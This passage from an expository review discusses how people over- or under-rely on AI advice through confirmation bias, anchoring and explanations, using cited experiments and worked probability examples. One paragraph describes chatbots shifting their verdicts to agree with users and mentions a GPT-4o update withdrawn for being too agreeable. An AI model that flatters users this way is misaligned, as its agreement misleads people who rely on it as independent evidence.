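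Links to outside sources take more effort to check than documents on the same screen. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier question-answering experiment in which listing sources was associated with lower overreliance, although participants clicked on any source only 22% to 28% of the time. Most of the benefit may have come from seeing a reputable name beside the answer. Relying on the name would be risky if a system cites reputable sources for claims they do not support, because users can discover the mismatch only by opening the sources. Even then, reading a source shows whether it supports the claim, but not whether the source itself is true.

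Some claims rest on calculations instead of documents. A chatbot analysing a shop's website might report that 31.3% of mobile visitors from South Africa abandon their purchases. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a system that attaches the steps of the analysis to each figure. In this example, 67.3% of the visitors put something in their cart and 36% reached the checkout, a difference of 31.3 percentage points. With these steps, users can check the calculation and see that the figure is a share of all these visitors. Among those who put something in their cart, about 46.5% left before the checkout.

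In two experiments with 90 people each, participants rated chatbot claims as accurate or inaccurate. They rated correct claims as more accurate when they could see these steps than when they saw no explanation. They also rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the steps than with computer code or no explanation. However, the system had marked the incorrect claims in red and highlighted the conflicting figure, so participants were responding to a check the software had already done. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether participants would have found the errors themselves.

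### Fluent reasons that did not produce the answer

Written reasons can also mislead when they are plausible but not faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find coherent, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer.

This can happen because a language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece to fit what came before. In their experiment, Marusich and colleagues instructed the model to give its prediction before its reasons, so the reasons could not have produced the prediction. The model wrote reasons to fit the prediction it had already given, and it could probably have written equally fluent reasons for the opposite one. The researchers' three styles of instruction produced the same prediction in 56 of 58 income cases and 55 of 58 student cases,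 but each style produced a different explanation.

Asking the model to reason before it answers does not remove the problem. The reasoning may influence the answer, but the model might have given the same answer after different reasoning.

Suppose a lender's program rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but a language model explains that her income is low for the size of the loan. A loan officer looks up her income and finds that it is low. The explanation passes this check because the stated fact is true and the reason is sensible, yet the program would have rejected her on any income. The officer could discover this by changing the income and running the program again, but not by reading the explanation more carefully. Researchers use similar tests, removing or masking parts of the input to see whether the answer changes.

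Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to whether an explanation improves a decision. If an AI guessed the exit of a maze and a separate program drew the path, the path would be an unfaithful explanation of the guess, but anyone could use it to confirm the exit. If an AI predicted whether a loan applicant will repay, a list of the exact weights it used would be perfectly faithful, but a loan officer couldn't use it to check the prediction. Faithfulness matters more when the question is about the AI itself. An officer who wants to know whether it discriminates by postcode needs the actual reasons for a rejection, which a plausible but unfaithful explanation could hide.

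## How confirmation bias shapes what people ask and read

To check an AI's answer, a user has to look for signs that it is wrong. Confirmation bias makes people less likely to look for those signs or take them seriously. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson reviewed the research in 1998 and considered the bias widespread and largely unintentional. According to *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), he identified four conditions that strengthen it: firm commitment to a belief, ambiguous evidence, a source that seems credible, and a wish to reach a particular conclusion. A list of feature weights from a hospital's own software can easily be ambiguous evidence from a source that seems credible.

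When users have to ask for information, the bias can affect whether they ask, what they ask, and how they weigh the reply.

### Whether to ask

One HIV clinician expected to open explanations only when the AI disagreed, which saves time. This rule works only with on-demand explanations, because with on-demand inference users must request the AI's recommendation before they can tell whether it agrees with them.

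Suppose a doctor and a program each rate the same 100 patients as high or low risk. Working alone, the doctor is correct for 70 of them and the program for 80. If the program is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the doctor is, both will be wrong for 6 patients (30% × 20% of 100). Because there are only two possible ratings, they will agree on all six. A doctor who opens explanations only when she disagrees with the program will therefore never open the ones for these patients.

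However, the doctor and the program often make errors on the same patients, because a misleading case can fool both. The table shows what happens if the doctor also misjudges the patient in 15 of the program's 20 errors.

| Of 100 patients | Independent errors | Three quarters of the AI's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
| Only the doctor right | 14 | 5 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 15 |
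| Both wrong | 6 | 15 |
| Doctor and AI agree | 62 | 80 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 10% | 19% |

Neither the doctor's accuracy nor the program's differs between the two columns. But with shared errors, she opens 20 explanations instead of 38, and the mistakes she never examines rise from six to 15. Even if every explanation she opened led her to the right answer, she would be right about 85 patients instead of 94.

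Clinicians and AI can be wrong about the same cases more often than chance would predict. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) gives counts from an experiment in which 109 clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The clinicians diagnosed each lesion alone and, at least two weeks later, with an AI's diagnosis and explanation. Across 1,508 cases, the clinicians' first diagnosis was wrong in 509 and the AI's in 296. If these errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about 100 cases (509 × 296 ÷ 1,508), but both were wrong in 150. The clinicians kept their wrong diagnosis in 131 of those 150 cases after seeing the AI's diagnosis and explanation.

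Wies and colleagues call the two sets of judgements independent because the clinicians gave their first diagnosis without the AI. That stops the AI from influencing the clinician, but it doesn't stop an unusual lesion from misleading both. The overlap between clinician and AI errors was greatest among the 15 most accurate clinicians. They made only 26 errors in their first diagnoses, but the AI was also wrong in 13 of those cases, compared with about five expected by chance. These numbers are small, but they make sense if skilled clinicians avoid the easy mistakes and mostly get wrong the cases that are hard for everyone.

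Some ethicists have proposed a similar rule for second opinions. Kempt and Nagel would let an AI provide the second opinion on a diagnosis, and would involve another doctor only if the AI's conclusion differed significantly from the first doctor's. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues warn that agreement between the AI and the doctor can also be dangerous, and would base the rule on the risk to patients and the AI's accuracy. The calculation above suggests that the rule should also depend on how much the AI's errors overlap with the doctors'.

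### What to ask

People tend to test an idea by looking for what they would expect to find if it were true. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha described this "positive test strategy" in 1987 and argued that it often works well. A doctor who suspects that a patient is at high risk will naturally check for high blood pressure. But the check is of little use if many low-risk patients have high blood pressure too.

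Suppose half of a doctor's patients are at high risk. High blood pressure is present in 80% of the high-risk patients and 60% of the others, so finding it raises the chance that a patient is at high risk only from 50% to 57%. Suppose also that a scan of the arteries comes back clear for 10% of high-risk patients and 60% of the others. A clear scan would lower the chance to 14%, and an abnormal one would raise it to 69%. The scan is the better test, but a doctor looking for support for a high-risk diagnosis may not think to ask about it.

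Experienced professionals also look for information that supports what they already think. In *Confirmatory Information Seeking Is Robust in Psychologists’ Diagnostic Reasoning* (Neal, MacLean and colleagues, 2024), psychologists formed an initial diagnosis and then chose what kind of information to test it with. In the first study, 92% chose information that would support the diagnosis. In the second, 131 psychologists with an average of 21 years' experience could choose three times, and the share choosing supporting information fell from 90% to 84% and then to 77%.

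Choosing information piece by piece may worsen confirmation bias. In experiments published in 2001, Eva Jonas and colleagues found that people favoured articles supporting their view more strongly when they chose and read them one at a time than when they picked from a full list. Someone who clicks through explanations or asks a chatbot questions also searches one step at a time.

Chatbots give users more freedom over what to ask, so the wording of a question can shape the reply. If a doctor asks "Why is this patient high risk?", an accurate reply will list reasons for high risk. Asking "Why is this patient low risk?" about the same patient might produce an equally fluent list of reasons for low risk, so a reply can be one-sided even without flattery.

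A chatbot may also change its verdict to match the user's. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and if raters prefer replies that agree with them, the training rewards agreement. A question such as "This looks high risk to me, don't you think?" reveals which answer the user would like. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable. Models have changed a lot since then, so that episode doesn't show how often current models do this. When a chatbot does adopt the user's view, its agreement provides no evidence about the patient.

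Asking for both sides can help. In the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants could discuss the questions with an older OpenAI model, which answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half the participants first read arguments that a language model had written for both answers.

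Participants who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer than the other group did. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Overall, this group answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for the other group and 75% for the model alone. They did not improve significantly more than the other group over the course of the task.

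The conversations also show that a model's answer can depend on when and how people ask. In 72 cases, participants reached the right answer even though the model had got the question wrong when asked directly. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In most of the others, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies.

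### How people weigh the reply

Even a user who asks a fair question may give more weight to the parts of the reply that fit what they already think. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its accuracy was 75%.

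After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This was true even of those who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The research did help somewhat, because participants moved further towards the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. But their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, about what they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. A separate group of 10 people who researched without any AI answer scored 73%.

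Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's answer. For example, an answer about contract law might state four rules correctly but misapply one. Looking up the four rules feels like checking the answer, but it doesn't reveal the mistake. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions written by the AI, but the list did not improve their results. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help.

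Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment can't rule out others. Some questions may have been so hard that online sources would have misled anyone. A stronger test would randomly assign some people to do the same research without first seeing the AI's answer, then compare both groups' confidence in that answer.

Explanations can also reassure people by repeating what they already believe. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) studied counsellors at six European job centres. A program rated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for at least a year. In three centres, counsellors also saw the features that had contributed most to the rating. Counsellors could keep or change the rating, then had to say how confident they were in the result.

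Counsellors' relative confidence rose when the explanation named a feature that they seemed to treat as a strong cause of unemployment. Wan and colleagues inferred these beliefs from the counsellors' decisions. The study covered only six centres, so local differences could have affected the result. The display may also have encouraged the bias, because for a "high" rating it listed six features, all of which raised the risk. A counsellor who already expected a high rating therefore saw only reasons to believe it.

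In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) looked for confirmation bias in how long people took to decide. They described 10 invented patients with both cancer and COVID-19 to 23 health professionals and asked whether to admit each one to hospital. For the first five patients, participants saw a program's recommendation and risk score. For the other five, they also saw the contributing features and a chart of earlier patients.

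| | Recommendation and score | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Median time when the decision matched the AI's | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Median time when it differed | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |
| Followed the AI's one wrong recommendation | 15 of 23 (65%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

In a study by Wysocki and colleagues, participants agreed with the AI more quickly when they had an explanation, even though they had more to read. The researchers suggest that explanations may increase confirmation bias by reassuring people about a decision they have already made. However, participants never recorded a judgement before seeing the recommendation, so nobody knows what they believed beforehand. Everyone also saw the explanations in the second half of the study, so they could have been faster because of practice. Participants took longer to disagree with the AI when they had an explanation, but this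 difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

Fewer participants followed a wrong recommendation when it came with an explanation, which suggests explanations might help in some cases. But the two wrong recommendations were about different patients, so one may have been easier to spot.

Users may judge an explanation by whether it matches their intuition about what matters. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, call this danger "explanation confirmation bias". In their experiment, 136 people answered questions about short texts with the help of an AI, and some saw highlights on the words its answer was based on. People who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with the explanations tended to do worse. However, the AI was wrong half the time, so trusting it was bound to lead to mistakes.

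### When the AI repeats a professional's mistake

False confirmation is especially hard to notice because nothing in the exchange suggests a problem. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied it with 11 physicians from three Swedish hospitals, who each judged whether 10 young children would have recurrent ear infections. Thinking aloud throughout, they answered first alone, then after seeing an AI's prediction, and again after seeing how much weight it gave to each risk factor. The AI was right about only six of the 10 children, but the physicians were told to assume it had been properly validated.

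| | Alone | With the AI's prediction | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right (66 judgements) | 53% | 67% | 79% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (44 judgements) | 45% | 32% | 25% |
| Overall accuracy (110 judgements) | 50% | 53% | 57% |

Almost no physician changed a wrong answer when the AI agreed with it, and the explanations did not fix this. In their comments, the physicians overlooked the possibility that the AI could be wrong when it confirmed their judgement.

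Rosenbacke attributes two-thirds of all the errors to false confirmation, but the accuracy figures imply that it can account for at most about half. The physicians and the AI were both wrong at first in about 24 cases, and the physicians made 47 errors at the end. False confirmation could account for about 24 of the 33 final errors on cases where the AI was wrong.

Mental health professionals also prefer an AI that agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, asked professionals and psychology students to make a preliminary diagnosis from a written case, then showed them a mock AI's recommendation. Participants trusted the recommendation more, and were more willing to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that contradicted them. The findings on trust are stronger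 evidence of confirmation bias than those on acceptance, since people who accept a matching recommendation are only keeping their own diagnosis.

Many medical judgements are numbers rather than a choice between diagnoses, so an AI's answer can be closer to or further from a doctor's. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. This estimate matters because a genetic test can give a false negative if a sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images without the AI and, two weeks later, judged the same images with the AI's estimate and examples of the cells it had identified. The AI was a real model that detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made many mistakes in the rest.

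The researchers first selected answers that were wrong by more than five percentage points and in which the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. Among these answers, each additional percentage point between the expert's first estimate and the AI's was associated with another 0.61 points between the final estimate and the AI's (p < 0.001).

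By itself, this figure is not evidence of confirmation bias, because experts who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate would produce it too. If the AI's estimate were 10 points from their first answer, they would end up 6.1 points away from it, and if it were 40 points away, they would end up 24.4 points away. To account for this, Rosbach and colleagues compared how much weight the experts gave to each estimate when the AI was close to their first answer and when it was not.

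| | AI within 15 points of the first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts seem to have given the AI more weight when it was close to their own view, which is consistent with confirmation bias. But the two groups of answers are not fully comparable, because the first includes only cases in which the AI and the expert erred in the same direction, while the second has no such restriction. It is also hard to tell which estimate a person relied on when the two are close together. The direct measure of reliance, which compares how far experts moved from their own estimate with how far they remained from the AI's, differs by only 0.06 between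 the groups.

The confidence gap is larger, but its cause is unclear. Clear images probably make experts both more confident and more likely to agree with the AI. Comparing each expert's confidence with and without the AI on the same image would help separate the AI's effect from that of image clarity.

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, so they added a 10-second countdown to half of the images. With the countdown, average reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 (p = 0.005), and the link between the starting and final distances weakened from 0.65 to 0.56. The researchers conclude that time pressure seemed to reduce confirmation bias, perhaps because hurried experts followed the AI whether or not it agreed with them.

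The apparent drop in bias could simply reflect the greater reliance on the AI. Experts who move further towards the AI's estimate on every image will end up closer to it, which lowers this figure even if they favour agreement as much as before. To check this, the researchers would have needed to compare the weights for close and distant estimates with and without the countdown.

### When it makes sense to favour agreement

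People who become more confident when an AI agrees with them are not necessarily biased. In the example of the 100 patients, where the doctor and the AI make errors independently, the doctor is right 70% of the time on her own. When the AI agrees with her, their shared answer is right 56 times out of 62, or 90%. When it disagrees, the AI is right 24 times out of 38, or 63%. She has good reason to feel more confident after agreement and to spend most of her checking time on disagreements.

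This makes some evidence of confirmation bias harder to interpret. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues gave 81 people without medical training eight short descriptions of symptoms and asked them to choose among three diagnoses. An AI voice then agreed with half of their choices and contradicted the other half. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose when the AI agreed and barely changed when it contradicted them.

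The researchers interpret this pattern as confirmation bias, but a sensible person might behave similarly. If the AI agrees with the doctor in the example, her confidence should rise from 70% to 90%. If it disagrees, she should switch to its answer with 63% confidence, only slightly less than she had before. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so they can't distinguish bias from good judgement. Their results do show that agreement can raise confidence even when it carries no information, since the script made the AI agree half the time whatever people chose.

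The pathologists may also have had good reason to give less weight to AI estimates that were far from their own. If an expert sees about 40% tumour cells and the AI reports 90%, the AI's estimate may well be wrong, as it was for many of the images.

But this defence depends on agreement being informative, and it is often much less informative than it seems. If the doctor shares three quarters of the AI's errors, 19% of the answers they agree on are wrong, barely below the AI's overall error rate. A doctor who assumes independent errors will expect only 10% to be wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists make this assumption, treating the AI's predictions as independent of their own information. The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight overall, so people can undervalue an AI's advice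 and still misjudge how informative its agreement is.

Agreement also adds little evidence that the AI is right when the person's own judgement is poor. The Swedish physicians were right half the time on their own, no better than chance. They initially agreed with the AI in about 59 cases, and the shared answer was right in about 35 of them (59%), compared with 60% for the AI alone.

With on-demand explanations, the doctor's view may not be independent, because the rating on the screen may already have anchored it. If she agrees with the program, she may be partly repeating its answer. The explanation doesn't give her an independent opinion either, because it comes from the same system as the rating. If the program has misclassified a former smoker as a current one, "high risk" and "smoker" both come from that error, and she should not count them as two pieces of evidence.

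## Anchoring on the AI's answer and on one's own first judgement

A doctor who sees an AI's "high risk" rating before examining a patient may stay close to that rating even when the examination suggests a lower risk. If she forms her own judgement first, she can anchor on that instead.

### Two accounts of anchoring

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the effect famous in 1974. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number the wheel landed on. People then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

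Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but not far enough. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, summarise later work on why: adjusting takes effort, and people tend to stop once they reach a plausible estimate. Suppose a doctor would have put a patient's risk at 10% on her own, but first sees the program's figure of 30%. She works downwards and stops at 22% because that seems reasonable. On this account, more time should bring her closer to 10%.

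Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed a different account in 1999, called selective accessibility. To consider whether an anchor could be right, people call to mind facts that fit it, which then come to mind more easily when they make their own estimate. A doctor wondering whether the risk could be 30% thinks of the patient's smoking and his father's heart attack, and less about his normal cholesterol. On this account, anchoring is partly a form of confirmation bias, though she doesn't have to believe the figure beforehand. Extra time may not help much if she spends it finding more support. An explanation that lists the reasons for "high risk" could make the anchoring worse, because it gives her more facts that fit the anchor.

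You can't tell from the final answer alone which process produced it. Rastogi and colleagues describe both processes with one formula, in which a rational person multiplies the odds before seeing the case, the odds from the evidence, and the odds from the AI's answer. In their model, a biased person raises one of these to the wrong power. Too much weight on the starting odds is confirmation bias, too much on the AI's answer is anchoring bias, and selective accessibility distorts the evidence.

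Suppose the starting odds are even, the patient's record favours low risk by 6 to 1, and the AI's rating favours high risk by 4 to 1.

- With the correct weights, the odds of high risk are 4 to 6, or 40%, and the doctor should write "low risk".
- If she raises the AI's odds to the power of 1.5, they become 8 to 1. The combined odds are 8 to 6, or 57%, and she writes "high risk".
- If she weighs the AI's rating correctly but overlooks some of the record, so that it seems to favour low risk by only 3 to 1, the combined odds are 4 to 3. That is also 57%.

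Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic* notes that large replications confirm that people's estimates shift toward an anchor, but often by less than in early studies. The classic results are therefore a poor guide to how much a program's rating will shift a doctor's judgement.

### The anchor in each arrangement

Automatic display and on-demand explanations both show the AI's answer from the start, so it can anchor the doctor before she has formed a view. On-demand inference delays the anchor only until she asks for the answer, and she makes any later checks with that answer in mind.

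When a doctor decides before seeing the AI's answer, her anchor is her own answer instead of the AI's, and she may be reluctant to change it once she has recorded it. Suppose she puts a patient's risk at 10%, the AI's figure is 30%, and she always moves a third of the way from the first figure to the second. She ends at about 17% if she decides first and about 23% if she sees the AI's figure first, even though she has the same information in both cases.

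In skin-diagnosis experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025) found that final accuracy was about the same whether people saw the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis. However, showing the AI's answer first tended to produce more people who were right only when the AI was.

### Time and first impressions

If people stop adjusting because it takes effort, more time should help. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 crowd workers, who predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants practised on 15 students, and the researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate. Participants then made 36 predictions with the AI's answer on the screen, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. For eight of these, the researchers had secretly reversed a correct AI answer.

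Participants rejected the reversed answers 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected the other answers about 10% of the time, however long they had. The trend was statistically significant, but nobody worked without the AI, so the extra time may have helped people predict better in general rather than reducing anchoring.

A second experiment, with 479 people, included a group without AI. Participants also received three facts about each student that the AI lacked, which gave them a chance to correct it. Some participants had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, while others always had 17.5 seconds. The table shows accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

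| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI's answer, 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI's answer, 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI's answer, 25 seconds, and a label giving the AI's confidence | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. The label seems to have helped, although no group had the label without the extra time. Even participants who had both did far worse than people who never saw the AI's answer. Across all cases, every group scored between 61% and 62%, because the gains from correct AI answers roughly offset the losses from wrong ones.

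People can also anchor on an early impression of the whole system. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) varied whether users saw a system's strengths or its weaknesses first. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of such experiments, users who saw the strengths early made significantly more errors. Those who saw the weaknesses early made fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they also underestimated the system.

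With on-demand inference, users choose the cases on which they form this impression. A doctor who first tries the program on a few straightward patients will probably see it do well, and may then trust it too much on a difficult one. Both studies are several years old, and neither tested the fluent written explanations that language models now produce.

### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

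An AI's recommendations may also change how much evidence people require before they say yes, and accuracy scores can hide this. Signal detection theory measures it separately, starting from two rates. For a doctor rating patients, the hit rate (H) is the share of high-risk patients she rates as high risk, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of low-risk patients she rates as high risk.

- Sensitivity, d' = Z(H) − Z(F), is how well she tells the two kinds of patient apart.
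- The decision criterion, c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)], is how much evidence she requires before saying "high risk".

Z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(0.50) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. When c is zero, she misses high-risk patients at the same rate as she raises false alarms over low-risk ones. The higher c is, the more evidence she needs before she says "high risk".

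Suppose a doctor rates 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients without a recommendation, and then a similar 200 with one.

| | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients found | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| False alarms | 20 of 100 | 29 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70.5% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.29 | 0.01 |

Her accuracy and sensitivity have barely changed, but she now finds 10 more high-risk patients and raises nine more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a patient than to treat one unnecessarily.

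In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for a shift of this kind. They gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words, including some misleading clues, and asked whether a particular theme was present. Participants completed 10 practice puzzles with feedback and 10 test puzzles without it. The AI's answers came from GPT-4, and the researchers set them to be right 70% of the time. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of five designs.

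| Design | What participants had besides the puzzle | Criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | – |
| Recommendation | The AI's yes or no | 0.19 lower |
| Recommendation and explanation | The AI's answer, an explanation and signs of its uncertainty | 0.34 lower |
| Recommendation and exploration | The AI's answer and interactive tools for exploring alternatives | 0.21 lower |
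| Hypothesis-driven | Evidence and uncertainty to explore, but no recommendation | 0.09 lower (could be chance) |

Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the designs, but all three designs with a recommendation significantly lowered the criterion. The criterion fell about as much when users could explore alternatives as when they saw only the recommendation. This is relevant to on-demand explanations, where users also see the AI's answer before looking into it. The criterion fell most in the design that added an explanation, but that design also added the signs of uncertainty.

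Participants who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion between the practice and test puzzles, while those with no AI or the hypothesis-driven design did not. The hypothesis-driven design took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for the recommendation alone.

The case for hypothesis-driven support is less clear than it appears in the table. The estimated drop is 0.09 with a standard error of 0.06, so the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 0.21, as large as the drop with a recommendation.

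A lower criterion was not necessarily worse, either. In Benk and Miller's statistical model, the criterion without AI was 1.16, so people were demanding a lot of evidence and probably missing many themes. Even with a recommendation and an explanation, it stayed well above zero. The shift would be more worrying in the researchers' motivating example, where forensic analysts use AI to identify suspects, because a false alarm there is a false accusation.

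It's also possible that participants didn't change their standard of evidence at all. Suppose someone working alone has a criterion of 1.16 and a sensitivity of 1, which give her a hit rate of about 25% and a false-alarm rate of about 5%. She then copies the AI's answer on one puzzle in 10 and judges the rest as before. If the AI has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, her own rates become about 30% and 7%, and her measured criterion falls to 0.99. Following the AI on a small share of puzzles could therefore produce most of the drop that Benk and Miller found with a recommendation alone.

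Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise does not protect people, because participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion did not differ. But the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so this is weak evidence about experienced doctors.

### Reasons that make wrong advice harder to override

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what written reasons add to an AI's answer. They gave 257 medical students 15 cases each, with five possible drugs per case. Students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. About half the students, chosen at random, also saw the AI's reasons. The AI was right about 73% of the time.

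The table shows the average share of points that students finally gave to the correct drug.

| | Advice alone | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| All cases, AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Student right at first, AI wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Student wrong at first, AI right | 74.6% | 88.4% |

Giving reasons for the AI's advice helped students when the advice was right and harmed them when it was wrong. Because the advice was usually right, the reasons raised the overall average by 3.3 percentage points. But students who saw reasons for wrong advice were more certain of their answers than students who saw only the wrong advice.

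The students' first judgements were weak anchors, and recording them did not stop the AI's answer from overriding them. In an earlier draft of Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, students who were right at first had given the correct drug 79.9% of their points before the AI contradicted them. The wrong advice alone more than halved that share, and adding the AI's reasons lowered it further. Experienced doctors might hold on to their judgements more firmly than students do.

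Half the students saw the AI's top two drugs with a probability for each, instead of a single recommendation. This did not protect them when the AI was wrong. In those cases, reasons lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who did not, although the standard errors are large enough that this difference could be chance.

All the students in the explanation groups saw the reasons automatically, but the results bear on people who open an explanation only when they disagree with the AI. Reasons had by far their largest effects when the student and the AI disagreed, adding about 14 points when the AI was right and removing about 14 when the student was right. When both were right, reasons added less than one point. A doctor who opens explanations only when she disagrees with the AI would therefore read them when they are most persuasive.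 That would help her overall if the AI is right in most of those disagreements, and hurt her if she is right in most of them.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to different kinds of explanation. Misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

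### When moving towards the AI's answer is sensible

Someone who moves towards a good adviser's answer may be learning from it. Collins raises this objection in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, using experiments by Rastogi and colleagues as an example. In the second experiment, people working alone were right about 62% of the time, and the researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate. If that had been true, and the AI's errors had been independent of people's own, the AI would have been right in about 78% of disagreements, and following it would have been sensible. In fact the AI was right only about 60% of the time, so under the same assumption it would have been right in about 48% of disagreements. Participants may have gone wrong mainly by believing what the researchers told them.

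Researchers can separate bias from learning by using an anchor that carries no information, like the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, because any movement towards it is a mistake. They can also give people the same information in different orders. The order should not affect the final answer, but the doctor ended at 17% or 23% depending on which figure came first.

Khanna and colleagues instead calculated how far a sensible student should move. Suppose a student gives the AI's drug a share p of her points before seeing the advice. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors fall equally on the other four drugs, each wrong drug has a 6.75% chance of being its recommendation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives her new share:

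- New share = 0.73p ÷ [0.73p + 0.0675 × (1 − p)]

The AI was 73% accurate, so a student who gave its chosen drug a 30% chance of being right before seeing its answer should give it 82% afterwards. If she gives it 95%, she is treating the AI as about 92% accurate. By this calculation, Khanna and colleagues found that students who saw the AI's reasons updated as if it were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Without reasons, the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%. All four figures are above the AI's true accuracy, and seeing reasons raised them both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

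The same rule gives a rough idea of how much of the change in the students' estimates was justified. If a student puts 80% on the correct drug and 5% on each of the others, and then sees the AI recommend a wrong one, she should lower the correct drug to about 54%. Students who were right at first and then saw wrong advice ended with an average of 36% on the correct drug when the advice came without reasons, and 21% when it came with them. An average over many students needn't behave like a single student, but the gap suggests they changed their estimates more than the AI's accuracy justified.

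This benchmark assumes that students knew how accurate the AI was and that its errors were independent of theirs. If they overestimated its accuracy, some of the excess comes from that mistaken belief and not from a failure to adjust. The comparison between students who saw reasons and those who didn't depends less on these assumptions, because students were randomly assigned to the two groups.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 experienced US critical care physicians to choose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each physician judged four to six difficult cases, one of them without AI. The options combined different amounts of fluid with drugs that raise blood pressure, and five experts had rated every combination in advance.

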